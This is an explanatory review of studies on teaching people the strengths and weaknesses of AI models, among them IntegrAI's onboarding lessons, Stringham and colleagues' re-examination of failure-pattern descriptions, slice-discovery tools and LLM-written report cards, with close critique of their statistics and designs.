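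This is better evidence than the earlier experiments with invented AI answers provided, because the AI was real and software produced the rules. But it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the gain.

One reason is that the comparison group had already read some behaviour descriptions. Every participant first saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy, people's average accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on several subgroups. The study therefore measures what the lessons add to the card. No group saw the AI's answers without the card, so the study can't show whether the card itself helped.

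The card for this task was not easy to use. According to Mozannar and colleagues, it gave the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. A user who doesn't know whether there is a traffic light cannot tell which figure applies. The user could calculate that the AI's "yes" is more reliable than its "no". If half of the photographs have a traffic light, an AI with these figures and an overall accuracy of 78% is right about 83% of the time when it says "yes" and 74% when it says "no". Few people will do that calculation, and the card could have stated the result. The other subgroups were easy to recognise, but the AI's accuracy on them differed little from its overall accuracy. For example, it was right on 75% of photographs taken in daytime or overcast weather, against 78% overall.

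Another reason for doubt is that people who had the simpler practice, which taught no descriptions, scored 3.2 points higher than the comparison group, more than half the gain from the full lessons. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain the gain from the full lessons, because the simpler practice did not raise accuracy significantly. But they did not compare the two kinds of onboarding directly. The difference is 2.2 points, with an interval of about −1.5 to 6 points based on the standard errors, so it is unclear whether the descriptions, recommendations and galleries added anything. No one tested trained users without the AI, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice at spotting blurred traffic lights.

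The wording of the descriptions gives further reason to doubt that they caused the gain. The ten descriptions that users learned were much vaguer than the night-highway example. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Several others fit most of the same photographs. None mentioned the AI's answer, although the regions could depend on it.

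The lessons may also have taught users to consult the AI when they couldn't see well, although none of the ten descriptions is about blur or distance. At the end, users explained in their own words how they had decided when to use the AI, and the researchers had GPT-4 summarise how the trained and untrained groups differed. In one summary, trained users turned to the AI when they were unsure, particularly when visibility was poor or objects were far away. A second summary suggests that they also considered the type of road and the presence of cars, which the descriptions do mention. The researchers call this analysis informal, but it fits the rise in use of the button from 16.5% to 25.5%. Trained users may have consulted the AI more because they had seen it find traffic lights that they had missed.

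### Exam questions with GPT-3.5

The second study used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The AI was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users saw its answer with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers chose 14 subjects: five in which the AI did much better than average, five much worse and four in between. Users answered 15 questions in each condition, and the onboarding had seven lessons. The study had no group with simpler practice because the budget didn't cover one.

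| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| AI's answers only | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| IntegrAI's lessons | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 |

GPT-3.5 alone scored 72.9% on these questions. The lessons made no significant difference, but the interval for their effect runs from about −5 to 4 points, so a modest gain is still possible.

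Users probably had little left to learn from the lessons, because the card for this study was much more useful than the one for the traffic lights. It listed the AI's accuracy as 86% on psychology and sociology, 85% on management and marketing, 44% on moral scenarios, 43% on machine learning and 42% on global facts, and users can usually tell which subject a question belongs to. One lesson taught that the AI was good at marketing questions, with 92% accuracy against 40% for people, but users who had read the card already knew most of that.

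There was also little to gain from overruling the AI, which scored below 50% on only three of the eight subject areas on the card. Ignoring the AI in those areas would have raised accuracy by about two points, (3/14) × (0.53 − 0.43), where 0.43 is the AI's accuracy there. This assumes that they made up three of the 14 subjects in the test and that people were right on 53% of those questions, as they were overall. The comparison group was already two points above the AI. A larger gain would require users to judge individual questions within a subject, which a description of the subject doesn't help them do.

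Another possible reason, Mozannar and colleagues suggest, is that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed users when to doubt its answers. In some, GPT-3.5 wrote that the question could not be answered from the information given, and a user who reads this hardly needs a rule about subjects. In their conference paper, however, they call the explanations convincing, which suggests that users accepted wrong answers because the reasons sounded good. Both may be true of different questions, but every user saw the explanations, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the lessons. Stringham and colleagues later investigated two other possible causes, the accuracy of the descriptions and the choice of team accuracy as the measure.

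Both AI models were superseded long ago. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being withdrawn, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for a close relative of the GPT-3.5 version in the study. A rule such as "don't rely on the AI for global facts" may be false for newer models. The arithmetic above also changes if a model is better than its users in every subject, because users without other sources then lose accuracy whenever they follow advice to ignore it. Newer language models could probably write better descriptions than GPT-3.5 did, but that would help only if the regions were worth describing.

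### Training before use and prompts during use

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes help given before a task, such as onboarding, from help given during a decision. IntegrAI's recommendations and the warnings in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment both appear during the decision. Neither reliably helped in these two studies, though one might expect such prompts to work better than lessons, which users have to remember.

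The two tasks gave different results, however. On the traffic lights, people who saw only the recommendations scored 4.2 points higher than the comparison group (interval from about zero to nine points), which is not significant but is compatible with a useful benefit. On the exam questions, the recommendations-only group scored 5.2 points lower than the comparison group (corrected p = 0.10) and took six seconds longer per question. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reported that recommendations without training made users less accurate, but their accuracy was lower only on the exam questions.

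The contrast with Cabrera and colleagues' results is also smaller than it first appears. In their study, people given descriptions clearly did better than the AI alone only on the two woodpeckers, which the AI got wrong four times out of five. Neither card in the IntegrAI studies listed a subgroup with an error rate that high.

Vague wording probably explains some of the difference. A screenshot of the exam task shows a question about which trait a child might inherit from a father: a tooth gap, a favourite colour, a sense of fun or a liking for dogs. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the tooth gap, but the recommendation is to ignore its answer because the AI is often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". A user who follows this advice will reject a correct answer, and one who sees that the advice is bad has reason to ignore the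 next recommendation.

Users may also distrust recommendations about whether to rely on an AI's answer. Participants had read that the recommendations compared their own estimated ability with the AI's and were "not always correct". A user who sees the AI's answer to a question, an explanation and a recommendation to ignore the answer needs time to decide which to believe. Mozannar suggested in MIT News that people given only the recommendations got confused, and added that "People also don't like being told what to do".

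The record of button presses supports this for untrained users but not for trained ones. On the traffic lights, untrained users with recommendations pressed the button on 21.4% of photographs, not much more than the comparison group. People who had taken the lessons pressed it on 66.5% when they saw recommendations and on 25.5% when they didn't. Some of these extra presses may have come on photographs where they agreed with the AI anyway. But their accuracy with recommendations was 79.9%, close to the AI's own 79.0% and lower than the 82.6% they reached without them. Training seems to have made people more willing to follow the recommendations, sometimes in place of their own good judgements. The paper reports no test of the difference in accuracy, so it may be due to chance.

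On the exam questions, a convincing explanation could have weakened the recommendations further. Users who have just read a plausible reason for an answer will probably give it more weight than a general warning about the subject. But users' accuracy fell below the AI's own, and it would have stayed the same if they had ignored the warnings, so it is more likely that some of them gave up right answers. A developer who shows a description beside each case therefore needs to be more certain that it is accurate than one who mentions it once in training, because users will see it while they are deciding.

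### Checking descriptions against new cases

The accuracy figures in IntegrAI's lessons are for regions in the embedding space, but users rely on the descriptions of those regions to decide where the figures apply, and a description can cover different cases from its region. If a region contains 50 photographs of empty highways at night, and its description leads users to include highways with traffic, the AI's accuracy on the cases they have in mind may be quite different from the figure they read. The only way to find out is to collect new cases that fit the description and measure the AI's accuracy on them.

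Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested descriptions written by people. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and used two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of photographs it did badly on. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and wrote down what kind of picture the model had trouble with. Some of the groups were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on pictures of the same object in general.

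Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. These were correct 73% of the time for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Software can therefore help people find real weak spots, although more than a quarter of the descriptions checked for Domino's groups were wrong.

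Users had no easy way to tell which descriptions were wrong. Johnson and colleagues found no association between how many of a group's photographs a description fitted and whether it was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two tools' groups. This is probably because the tools search for errors. If a model misses some stop signs in snow but finds most of them, a tool can collect only the photographs in which the model missed the sign. All of the photographs then show snow, and the user reasonably but wrongly concludes that the model fails in snow.

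People also disagreed about what they were seeing. Three students described each group, and for the two tools' groups, all three gave the same description (such as broccoli on pizza) in only 25% of cases. For 30% of groups, they gave three different descriptions. A language model would always produce a description, but that would only hide that several others fit equally well.

One way to avoid the mismatch is to label the cases before grouping them. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that group errors first and describe them afterwards, as Domino and IntegrAI do, from methods that label every case first and then search for labels, or combinations of labels, on which the model performs poorly. If each photograph already has labels such as "night" and "no cars", the accuracy figure applies to exactly the cases that the description names, as long as the labels are right. A developer would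 measure accuracy on reviews of under 50 words in the same way. However, poor labels give poor subgroups, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 yes-or-no labels, there are 4,060 ways to choose three.

More recent methods try to link descriptions to errors in other ways. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that make their decisions through named concepts. It groups errors by the concepts that contributed to them and describes each group with those same concepts, so it needs no separate language model to guess what the cases have in common. Most AI systems are not built this way. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) keeps a person in the process. Software groups a language model's errors at spotting toxic comments, and the person judges whether selected comments belong to the same group. On several groups, the method did well with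 judgements on only 2–10% of the comments. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier tools were mostly for image classification and a few narrow language tasks, whereas language models can produce a far wider range of outputs.

When researchers search through many subgroups, some will also look weak by chance. Mozannar and colleagues chose the subgroups on their cards by testing each one for a significant difference from average accuracy, without correcting for the number of tests. They acknowledge that a rigorous analysis would need this correction, and that many of the differences might then no longer be significant.

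*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a check for such chance findings. For each property, such as "long question", the software compares the model's error rate on cases with and without it. It then repeats the comparison many times, each time shuffling the property at random among the cases, to measure how large a difference chance alone can produce. A property passes if its real difference stands out from the shuffled ones and is still at least ten points, in the same direction, on a separate set of cases.

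They tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from 2025. They designed 160 questions that required the model to look up codes in linked tables. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and the check confirmed this pattern. The check confirmed no pattern on 150 questions from one public test and 115 from another. Standard statistical methods gave the same result.

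The model's errors on the public tests may still have had a pattern. In simulations with samples of that size, the check detected a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached a detection rate of about 80% only when the difference was around 36 points with the first test's sample and 46 with the second's. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. By a standard calculation, a developer who tests a single subgroup, chosen in advance, needs nearly 400 cases inside it and as many outside to have an 80% chance of detecting an error rate of 50% inside the subgroup against 40% outside.

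## Teaching people where language models fail: the 2025 re-examination

IntegrAI's lessons had not made people more accurate when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues considered three explanations for this. GPT-3.5's errors may have had no pattern worth teaching, the software may have described the pattern badly, or people may have learned something that team accuracy did not reflect. The researchers found patterns worth teaching, but the software they tested had mixed success in finding them. In a small user study, teaching made people better at saying when to use the AI, although a few oddly scored questions probably account for most of that gain.

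### Coverage and error ratio

A failure pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the AI's errors and the AI is often wrong where it applies. Stringham and colleagues define a measure for each of these. For the group of cases that fit a description,

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and 30 of those errors are among 60 questions about chemistry. The chemistry pattern has a coverage of 30/200 = 15% and an error ratio of 1, since there are 30 wrong answers and 30 right ones. The error ratio is easy to confuse with an error rate, but a ratio of 1 means the AI is wrong half the time, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is wrong one time in three.

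Widening a description usually raises its coverage but lowers its error ratio. For example, "needs a calculation" might fit 400 of the questions, including 110 that the AI gets wrong. Its coverage would be 55%, but its error ratio would be only 110/290 = 0.38, and a user who avoided the AI on all 400 questions would give up 290 right answers.

Neither measure shows how much a user could gain. If the AI is right on 50% of the 60 chemistry questions and a user is right on 70%, the user gets 60 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 12 more right by ignoring the AI on those questions. That raises accuracy over the whole set by only 1.2 percentage points, although the pattern covers 15% of the errors.

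The right thresholds for error ratio and coverage depend on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues note that an error ratio of 0.33 may seem too low to mention to users, but could justify a warning in medical diagnosis. They recommend agreeing on thresholds with the people affected or trying a range of values. In their own analysis, they used a single error ratio threshold of 0.5 and set no minimum for coverage.

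### Patterns in exam and school questions

The researchers looked for patterns using labels the questions already had, so this step didn't depend on software finding or describing anything. For MMLU, the exam collection from the IntegrAI study, the labels were subjects, and the researchers concentrated on mathematics and health. They also used 4,900 school maths problems that Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) had generated with GPT-4 in *MathCAMPS*. Each problem tests one of 49 skills from the American curriculum, such as multiplying fractions.

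GPT-3.5 passed the cut-off of 0.5 in all five of MMLU's maths subjects, which contain every maths error. The resulting lesson, "don't rely on it for maths", is simple but doesn't help anyone choose between maths questions. In health, two subjects passed the cut-off, and they contain 36.7% of the health errors.

One of the two was virology, where errors in the test may explain some of the apparent failures. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, compared with an estimated 6.49% of questions across all subjects. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. A developer who relied on these results to warn users about virology could steer them away from correct answers.

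On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. In Anthropic's Claude 3 family, Opus had four patterns, and Sonnet and Haiku had seven each. Stringham and colleagues conclude that a lack of patterns to teach was not why the earlier lessons failed, which seems right for GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

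### Fewer patterns in stronger models

GPT-4o's result suggests that descriptions will help users less as models improve. Mishra and colleagues measured its accuracy on the full set at 92% (roughly 390 errors) and GPT-3.5's at 87% (roughly 640). GPT-4o's one pattern therefore covers about 44 errors, and GPT-3.5's five cover about 240. Even users who never made a mistake could gain only about 0.9 percentage points by learning GPT-4o's pattern, compared with 4.9 for GPT-3.5's five.

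The analysis probably exaggerates this decline, partly because stronger models are less likely to reach the cut-off. A group counts only if the model gets at least a third of it wrong. That error rate is 2.6 times GPT-3.5's average but 4.2 times GPT-4o's, and it would be 33 times the average of a model that was right 99% of the time. Such a model could have obvious weak spots and still show no patterns by this standard.

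Stringham and colleagues also left out one skill, solving pairs of equations with two unknowns, because accuracy on it was 0% and would have skewed the results. This looks like the most valuable pattern to teach for GPT-4o. Mishra and colleagues ranked GPT-4o first overall but 22nd on this skill. GPT-4o scored 64% on eighth-grade problems, which test only three skills. A model would score about that if it failed one skill completely and got nearly everything else right. A skill has 100 problems on average, so this one could account for about a quarter of GPT-4o's errors.

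Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's tendency to use decimal approximations when it works with fractions. A description that mentioned this would be more useful than "often wrong on pairs of equations", because a user could then ask for exact fractions.

Researchers will need a lower cut-off to find weak spots in better models. Descriptions of those weak spots would then be more useful for choosing which answers to check than for deciding when to overrule the model. If a model is right on 90% of its weakest group, few people would do better by overruling it there.

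It is less clear whether the remaining errors will follow patterns. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts. Models became less consistent the longer they reasoned, while the effect of greater capability depended on the task's difficulty. Inconsistent errors can still cluster in one kind of question, so a description such as "often wrong on long calculations" could be true even if nobody can predict which attempt will fail.

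*CritICL* (2026) offers some evidence that failure patterns persist across models. It compared how common different types of failure were in smaller and larger models from the same family, and found much the same order. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.88 for the Llama models, where 1 means an identical order. An old model's weak spots are therefore a sensible place to start testing its successor.

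### Four ways to find the patterns

Stringham and colleagues used the labelled groups as an answer key to test four methods for finding failure patterns. All four used GPT-4o to write the descriptions.

The simplest method is direct prompting. GPT-4o receives every question the AI got wrong, with instructions to write short descriptions of what the questions have in common and to avoid vague words such as "complex". D5, a tool for comparing two collections of text, also uses the questions the AI got right. It proposes differences between the two sets and then checks each proposal against individual questions.

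IntegrAI still looks for regions in an embedding space, but the researchers set it to search only for the AI's errors, not for places where people and the AI differ. The last method, mapper graphs, sorts the embeddings into small overlapping clusters. It merges neighbouring clusters that contain errors as long as doing so raises the product of coverage and error ratio, then applies the direct prompt to each merged cluster.

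Another language model, o3-mini, compared every description with every known pattern and rated the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The recall score averages the best rating each known pattern received. For abstract algebra, a description from direct prompting that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups received a 4, while one from IntegrAI about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" received a 3. Stringham and colleagues consider descriptions rated 4 generally detailed enough to teach, but say those rated 3 often omit something important and may mislead.

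They checked o3-mini's ratings of the direct-prompting descriptions against those of a human judge. The two differed by 0.051 points on average. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.744 or 0.838, depending on how heavily large disagreements were penalised. This is good agreement, but the check covered only one of the four methods.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
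|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school maths | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school maths | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school maths | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

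Direct prompting averaged about 3.6, compared with 3.0 for D5 and 2.9 for IntegrAI, though it came last on Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's single pattern was no easier to find than several patterns, contrary to what the researchers had expected. When they also gave each method the AI's written reasoning, direct prompting's score rose from 3.00 to 3.67 on GPT-4o but fell from 3.92 to 3.00 on Claude 3 Opus. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to focus more on how many steps a problem needed and less on its topic.

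The highest scores, on MMLU maths, may be the least informative, because every maths subject was a known pattern and a method could do well by naming branches of mathematics without discovering where GPT-3.5 fails. Recall also does not penalise false descriptions, and Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge everything a method produces. D5 and IntegrAI were also given the number of patterns to look for, which a developer testing a new model would not know.

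Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why the earlier lessons failed, and IntegrAI's low scores on MMLU fit that explanation. But better descriptions might still have added little to the accuracy card that users had already read.

### Newer search methods

Direct prompting's lead may not hold against better ways of grouping questions. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label each question with the skill it tests. Software then arranges similar skills in a tree, from broad to narrow, and searches for branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. A branch counts as a weakness only if all of its sub-branches with enough questions are weak too. If a model does poorly on abstract algebra but not on basic arithmetic, the weakness is therefore reported as "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

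Zeng and colleagues created synthetic test results with ten planted weaknesses and compared how well different methods recovered them. EvalTree usually did better than QualEval, which sorts questions into a flat list of skills, and TextDiff, a forerunner of D5. They didn't test a method that uses only the errors, as direct prompting does, so it is unclear whether EvalTree would do better than that approach.

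These methods can find only weaknesses that an existing test covers. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new questions with checkable answers. The search alternates between unexplored topics and small variations on questions the AI being tested has already failed. The method then groups the failures by kind of mistake as well as topic. To keep descriptions from becoming too broad, it compares failures at the edge of each group with similar questions the AI got right.

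When the search started from MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 38% of the questions the search produced, Grok 4.1 Fast on 47% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 68%. The search looks for failures, so these are not the error rates users would see. But they show that models that score high on standard tests can still have plenty of failures to describe.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions by which of 18 models pass or fail them. This grouping can predict well where a model will fail, but it helps a user only if the questions in a group also share something recognisable.

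### The user study

In the last part of their work, Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people the descriptions from the original IntegrAI study, so any improvement in the result could not be due to better descriptions. Each person first read 20 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain. They didn't have to answer the questions. They then learned the descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

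Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 times the spread of individual gains (Cohen's d = 0.88), which researchers usually call a large effect. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and those with one gained 11. At least one person scored only 25% after the teaching.

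| Subject of the question | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| No matching description | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues conclude that the teaching worked, and that team accuracy had failed to reveal it.

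### Where the gain came from

The row for questions with no matching description gives reason to doubt this. Stringham and colleagues added five such questions to see whether people would apply the descriptions too widely. They counted participants as successful if they recognised that no description applied, so the right response seems to have been "uncertain". Participants could hardly have known this before seeing any descriptions, and none got these questions right the first time.

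If five of the 20 questions were of this kind, a rise from 0% to 63% on them would add 0.25 × 63, or about 16 percentage points, to the overall score. The average gain for all participants must be between the two groups' averages of 11 and 20 points. The five questions therefore account for at least three quarters of the gain, and possibly all of it. The average change on the other 15 could range from a loss of six points to a gain of six. This assumes that the overall scores include the five questions, as the paper's description implies.

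The significant result is for the total score and doesn't show that people became better at predicting where GPT-3.5 fails, though knowing when a description doesn't apply is a useful skill.

The study also had no control group. People who see the same questions twice may do better because they have had more time to think or have worked out what the researchers are looking for. Repetition doesn't always help much, though. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. That was a different task, so it can't replace the missing control group.

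*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) shows that a control group is practical even in schools. Middle-school students who had attended a short workshop on AI were less likely than a control group to accept underspecified prompts, and they asked more follow-up questions. The workshop taught general habits rather than the weak spots of a particular model, but a study of failure patterns could use the same design.

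The choice of participants is another weakness. Stringham and colleagues had planned to recruit through Prolific, but some of the six people in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses, so they recruited doctoral students in language processing and the students' friends instead. This group probably took more care than paid strangers, but may also have guessed what result the researchers hoped for.

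Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a control group or a newer model.

### Descriptions applied to the wrong questions

The results for individual subjects are more informative than the overall score. Apart from business ethics, people improved only on subjects that the descriptions mentioned. The large gain on global facts is plausible, since people may well expect a chatbot to be good at facts until someone tells them otherwise.

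None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but people seem to have applied the one about GPT-3.5 doing well on questions related to sociology. They predicted failure on 16 moral scenarios before the teaching and on only three afterwards. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 64% to 12%, so failure must have been the right prediction for most of them. The teaching was meant to reduce over-reliance, but it probably increased it on moral scenarios.

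People also applied warnings too widely. After reading a description of GPT-3.5 as often wrong on questions involving maths and quantitative calculations, they predicted success on two machine-learning questions instead of seven and on ten statistics questions instead of 16. Their predictions became less accurate in both subjects. Applying the warning to statistics was understandable, because MMLU classes high-school statistics as mathematics and GPT-3.5 met the researchers' cut-off for a failure pattern in every maths subject.

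For high-school computer science, where no description came close, accuracy was 33% both times.

The earlier chemistry example shows how much harm such mistakes can do. A user who is right on 70% of questions gains 12 right answers by ignoring the AI on the 60 chemistry questions. Suppose this user also ignores it on 100 biology questions because biology seems similar. Outside chemistry, the AI is right on 770 of 940 questions, or 82%. If that rate holds for biology, the user loses about 12 right answers there, which cancels the gain from chemistry.

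A description could state where it stops applying, for example "good at sociology, but often wrong on moral scenarios". The contrasting examples in the 2021 teaching method and the edge cases that Huang and colleagues collect serve a similar purpose. But each exception makes a description longer. Software could instead match descriptions to questions, as the interface did in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. Stringham and colleagues list this matching as a problem that still needs work.

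### Distrusting an answer without having a better one

Stringham and colleagues chose their measure because people can learn when to distrust an AI without getting better at the task. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5 answered 42% of global-facts questions correctly, while guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the answer therefore does best to accept GPT-3.5's, even after learning that it is probably wrong. Someone who had learned nothing would also accept it, so team accuracy would be the same. Outside the experiment, the person who had learned the pattern could look up the answer, ask a colleague or avoid repeating GPT-3.5's answer as fact.

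The same reasoning also counts against the new measure. Participants said whether they would use the AI, which is slightly different from predicting whether it would be right. A person who expected GPT-3.5 to fail but had no better option could sensibly choose to use it, and the study would count this as a mistake. Some people in the pilot assumed they could consult other resources, which would have made it sensible for them not to use the AI. Asking participants how likely the AI was to be right would have avoided the problem.

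As Stringham and colleagues say, we don't yet know how to guide people who rightly distrust an answer but can't produce a better one. Part of the solution may be to describe errors that people can spot without being able to solve the problem. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models, and sorted the mistakes into 17 types.

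Knowing about many of these types, such as calculation errors, is of little use to someone deciding whether to ask the AI a question, because nothing in the question shows that the calculation will go wrong. But the second most common type was leaving out something the task required, such as part of the answer or a detail the user had asked for. Users can check for this by comparing the answer with their request. A description such as "often answers only part of a question" could therefore help people who have no answer of their own, although nobody seems to have tested one.

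## Written summaries of a general-purpose model's strengths and weaknesses

The descriptions so far each covered one task or one collection of test questions. People ask a chatbot about anything from tax forms to physics problems, and nobody could learn its failure patterns for every subject. A developer could instead write a summary for each subject, which users look up when they need it. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had one language model write such summaries of other models.

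### How a model writes a report card

The evaluating model, usually Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read 40 questions on a subject and another model's answers to them, eight at a time. After each batch, it wrote notes on that model's performance, sorted by subtopic. It added these to the card, or merged them with the existing notes if the combined text was too long. After five batches, the card had about ten entries. Yang and colleagues also tried giving the evaluator everything at once, but those summaries tended to be too general.

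According to one entry, from a card on how Meta's Llama 3 70B handles high-school physics, the model has "a solid understanding of Newton's laws" and uses the equations of motion correctly. But it also shows "a misunderstanding of Newton's third law in identifying action-reaction pairs" and makes mistakes about forces on inclined planes. A reader could predict from this that Llama will correctly calculate how far a braking car travels, but would check its answer about which force pairs with the weight of a book on a table.

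The entry doesn't give the probability that either answer is right, and there is too little evidence behind it to estimate one. With 40 questions and about ten entries, each entry is based on roughly four questions, or a few more if some questions count towards several entries. A single wrong answer may be the only evidence that Llama is bad at inclined planes.

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does give frequencies. A judging model comments on every answer, and software groups the comments into recurring problems and counts them. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found nothing wrong with 78.4% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers to a set of maths word problems, calculation errors in 13.2% and a misunderstanding of the problem in 11.8%. GPT-4o had no answer key, so these figures show how often it criticised answers and are not proven error rates. Like many of the error types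 that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, most of these problems can be seen only in the answer. The tool is for developers. The 12 AI practitioners and researchers who tried it rated its usefulness higher than its trustworthiness, and some found the descriptions vague.

### What the tests of the cards measured

Yang and colleagues tested the cards for three qualities. People took part in only one of the tests.

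| Quality | Reader | Reader's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A language model (Llama 3.1 405B) | Match two cards to two sets of answers | Right 62–75% of the time on exam subjects, where chance is 50% |
| Faithfulness | A language model (GPT-4o mini) | Choose the better of two models from their cards | Closer to the models' real ranking than the alternatives tried |
| Interpretability | 18 volunteers | Rate excerpts from 1 to 5 | Averages above 4 |

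A card is specific if it fits one model and not another. To test this, the reader received two models' cards and both models' answers to the same three questions, and had to match each card to the right set of answers. It was right 69% of the time on average across seven exam subjects, compared with 63% when it had a few sample answers from each model instead of the cards.

A much simpler rule was right 67% of the time, almost as often as the reader of the cards, which was right 69% of the time. The rule assigned the better set of answers to whichever model had the higher overall score in the subject. It used an answer key, which the reader lacked. Even so, the reader may have got most of its accuracy from a general impression of which model was better, and little from details such as action-reaction pairs.

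The cards were more useful on two safety topics, which covered whether a model would consent to becoming less helpful, harmless and honest, and whether it would prefer an immediate reward. The reader matched 74% and 80% of these cards correctly, compared with 56% and 60% for the simple rule. Sample answers did better (90% and 95%), partly because models have recognisable turns of phrase. When Yang and colleagues removed the differences in style, the cards did better than the samples. Prose may therefore be more useful for describing how a model tends to behave than how accurate it is, which a number conveys fairly well.

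The result also depended heavily on the reader. In a further test on four exam subjects, Llama 3.1 405B matched between 70% and 84% of the cards correctly. The much smaller Llama 3 8B matched between 43% and 49%, no better than chance. Nobody has measured how well human readers would do.

For faithfulness, GPT-4o mini read pairs of cards and chose the better model each time. Yang and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every model starts at 1,200, and after each comparison

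new rating = old rating + 32 × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the chance of winning implied by the two current ratings. They calculated a second set of ratings from the real answers, with a model winning a question if it was right and its opponent wrong. The ratings from the cards followed these more closely than ratings from sample answers did, or the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers. This test checks whether a card gives the right idea of a model's overall level in a subject. A card that named the wrong weak spots could still pass.

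The volunteers, who knew the subjects, gave 230 ratings of cards that GPT-4o had written. For each rating, they saw a question, the model's answer and an excerpt from its card, and scored the excerpt for relevance, informativeness and clarity. Because they could see the answer, they didn't have to predict it. A language model had also chosen the excerpt, whereas a user would normally have to find the relevant part of the card alone. When Llama 3.1 70B rated excerpts under the same instructions, its ratings were weakly correlated with the volunteers' (0.27 for relevance, 0.31 for informativeness and 0.04 for clarity). That is a reason not to assume that people would do as well as the models did in the other two tests.

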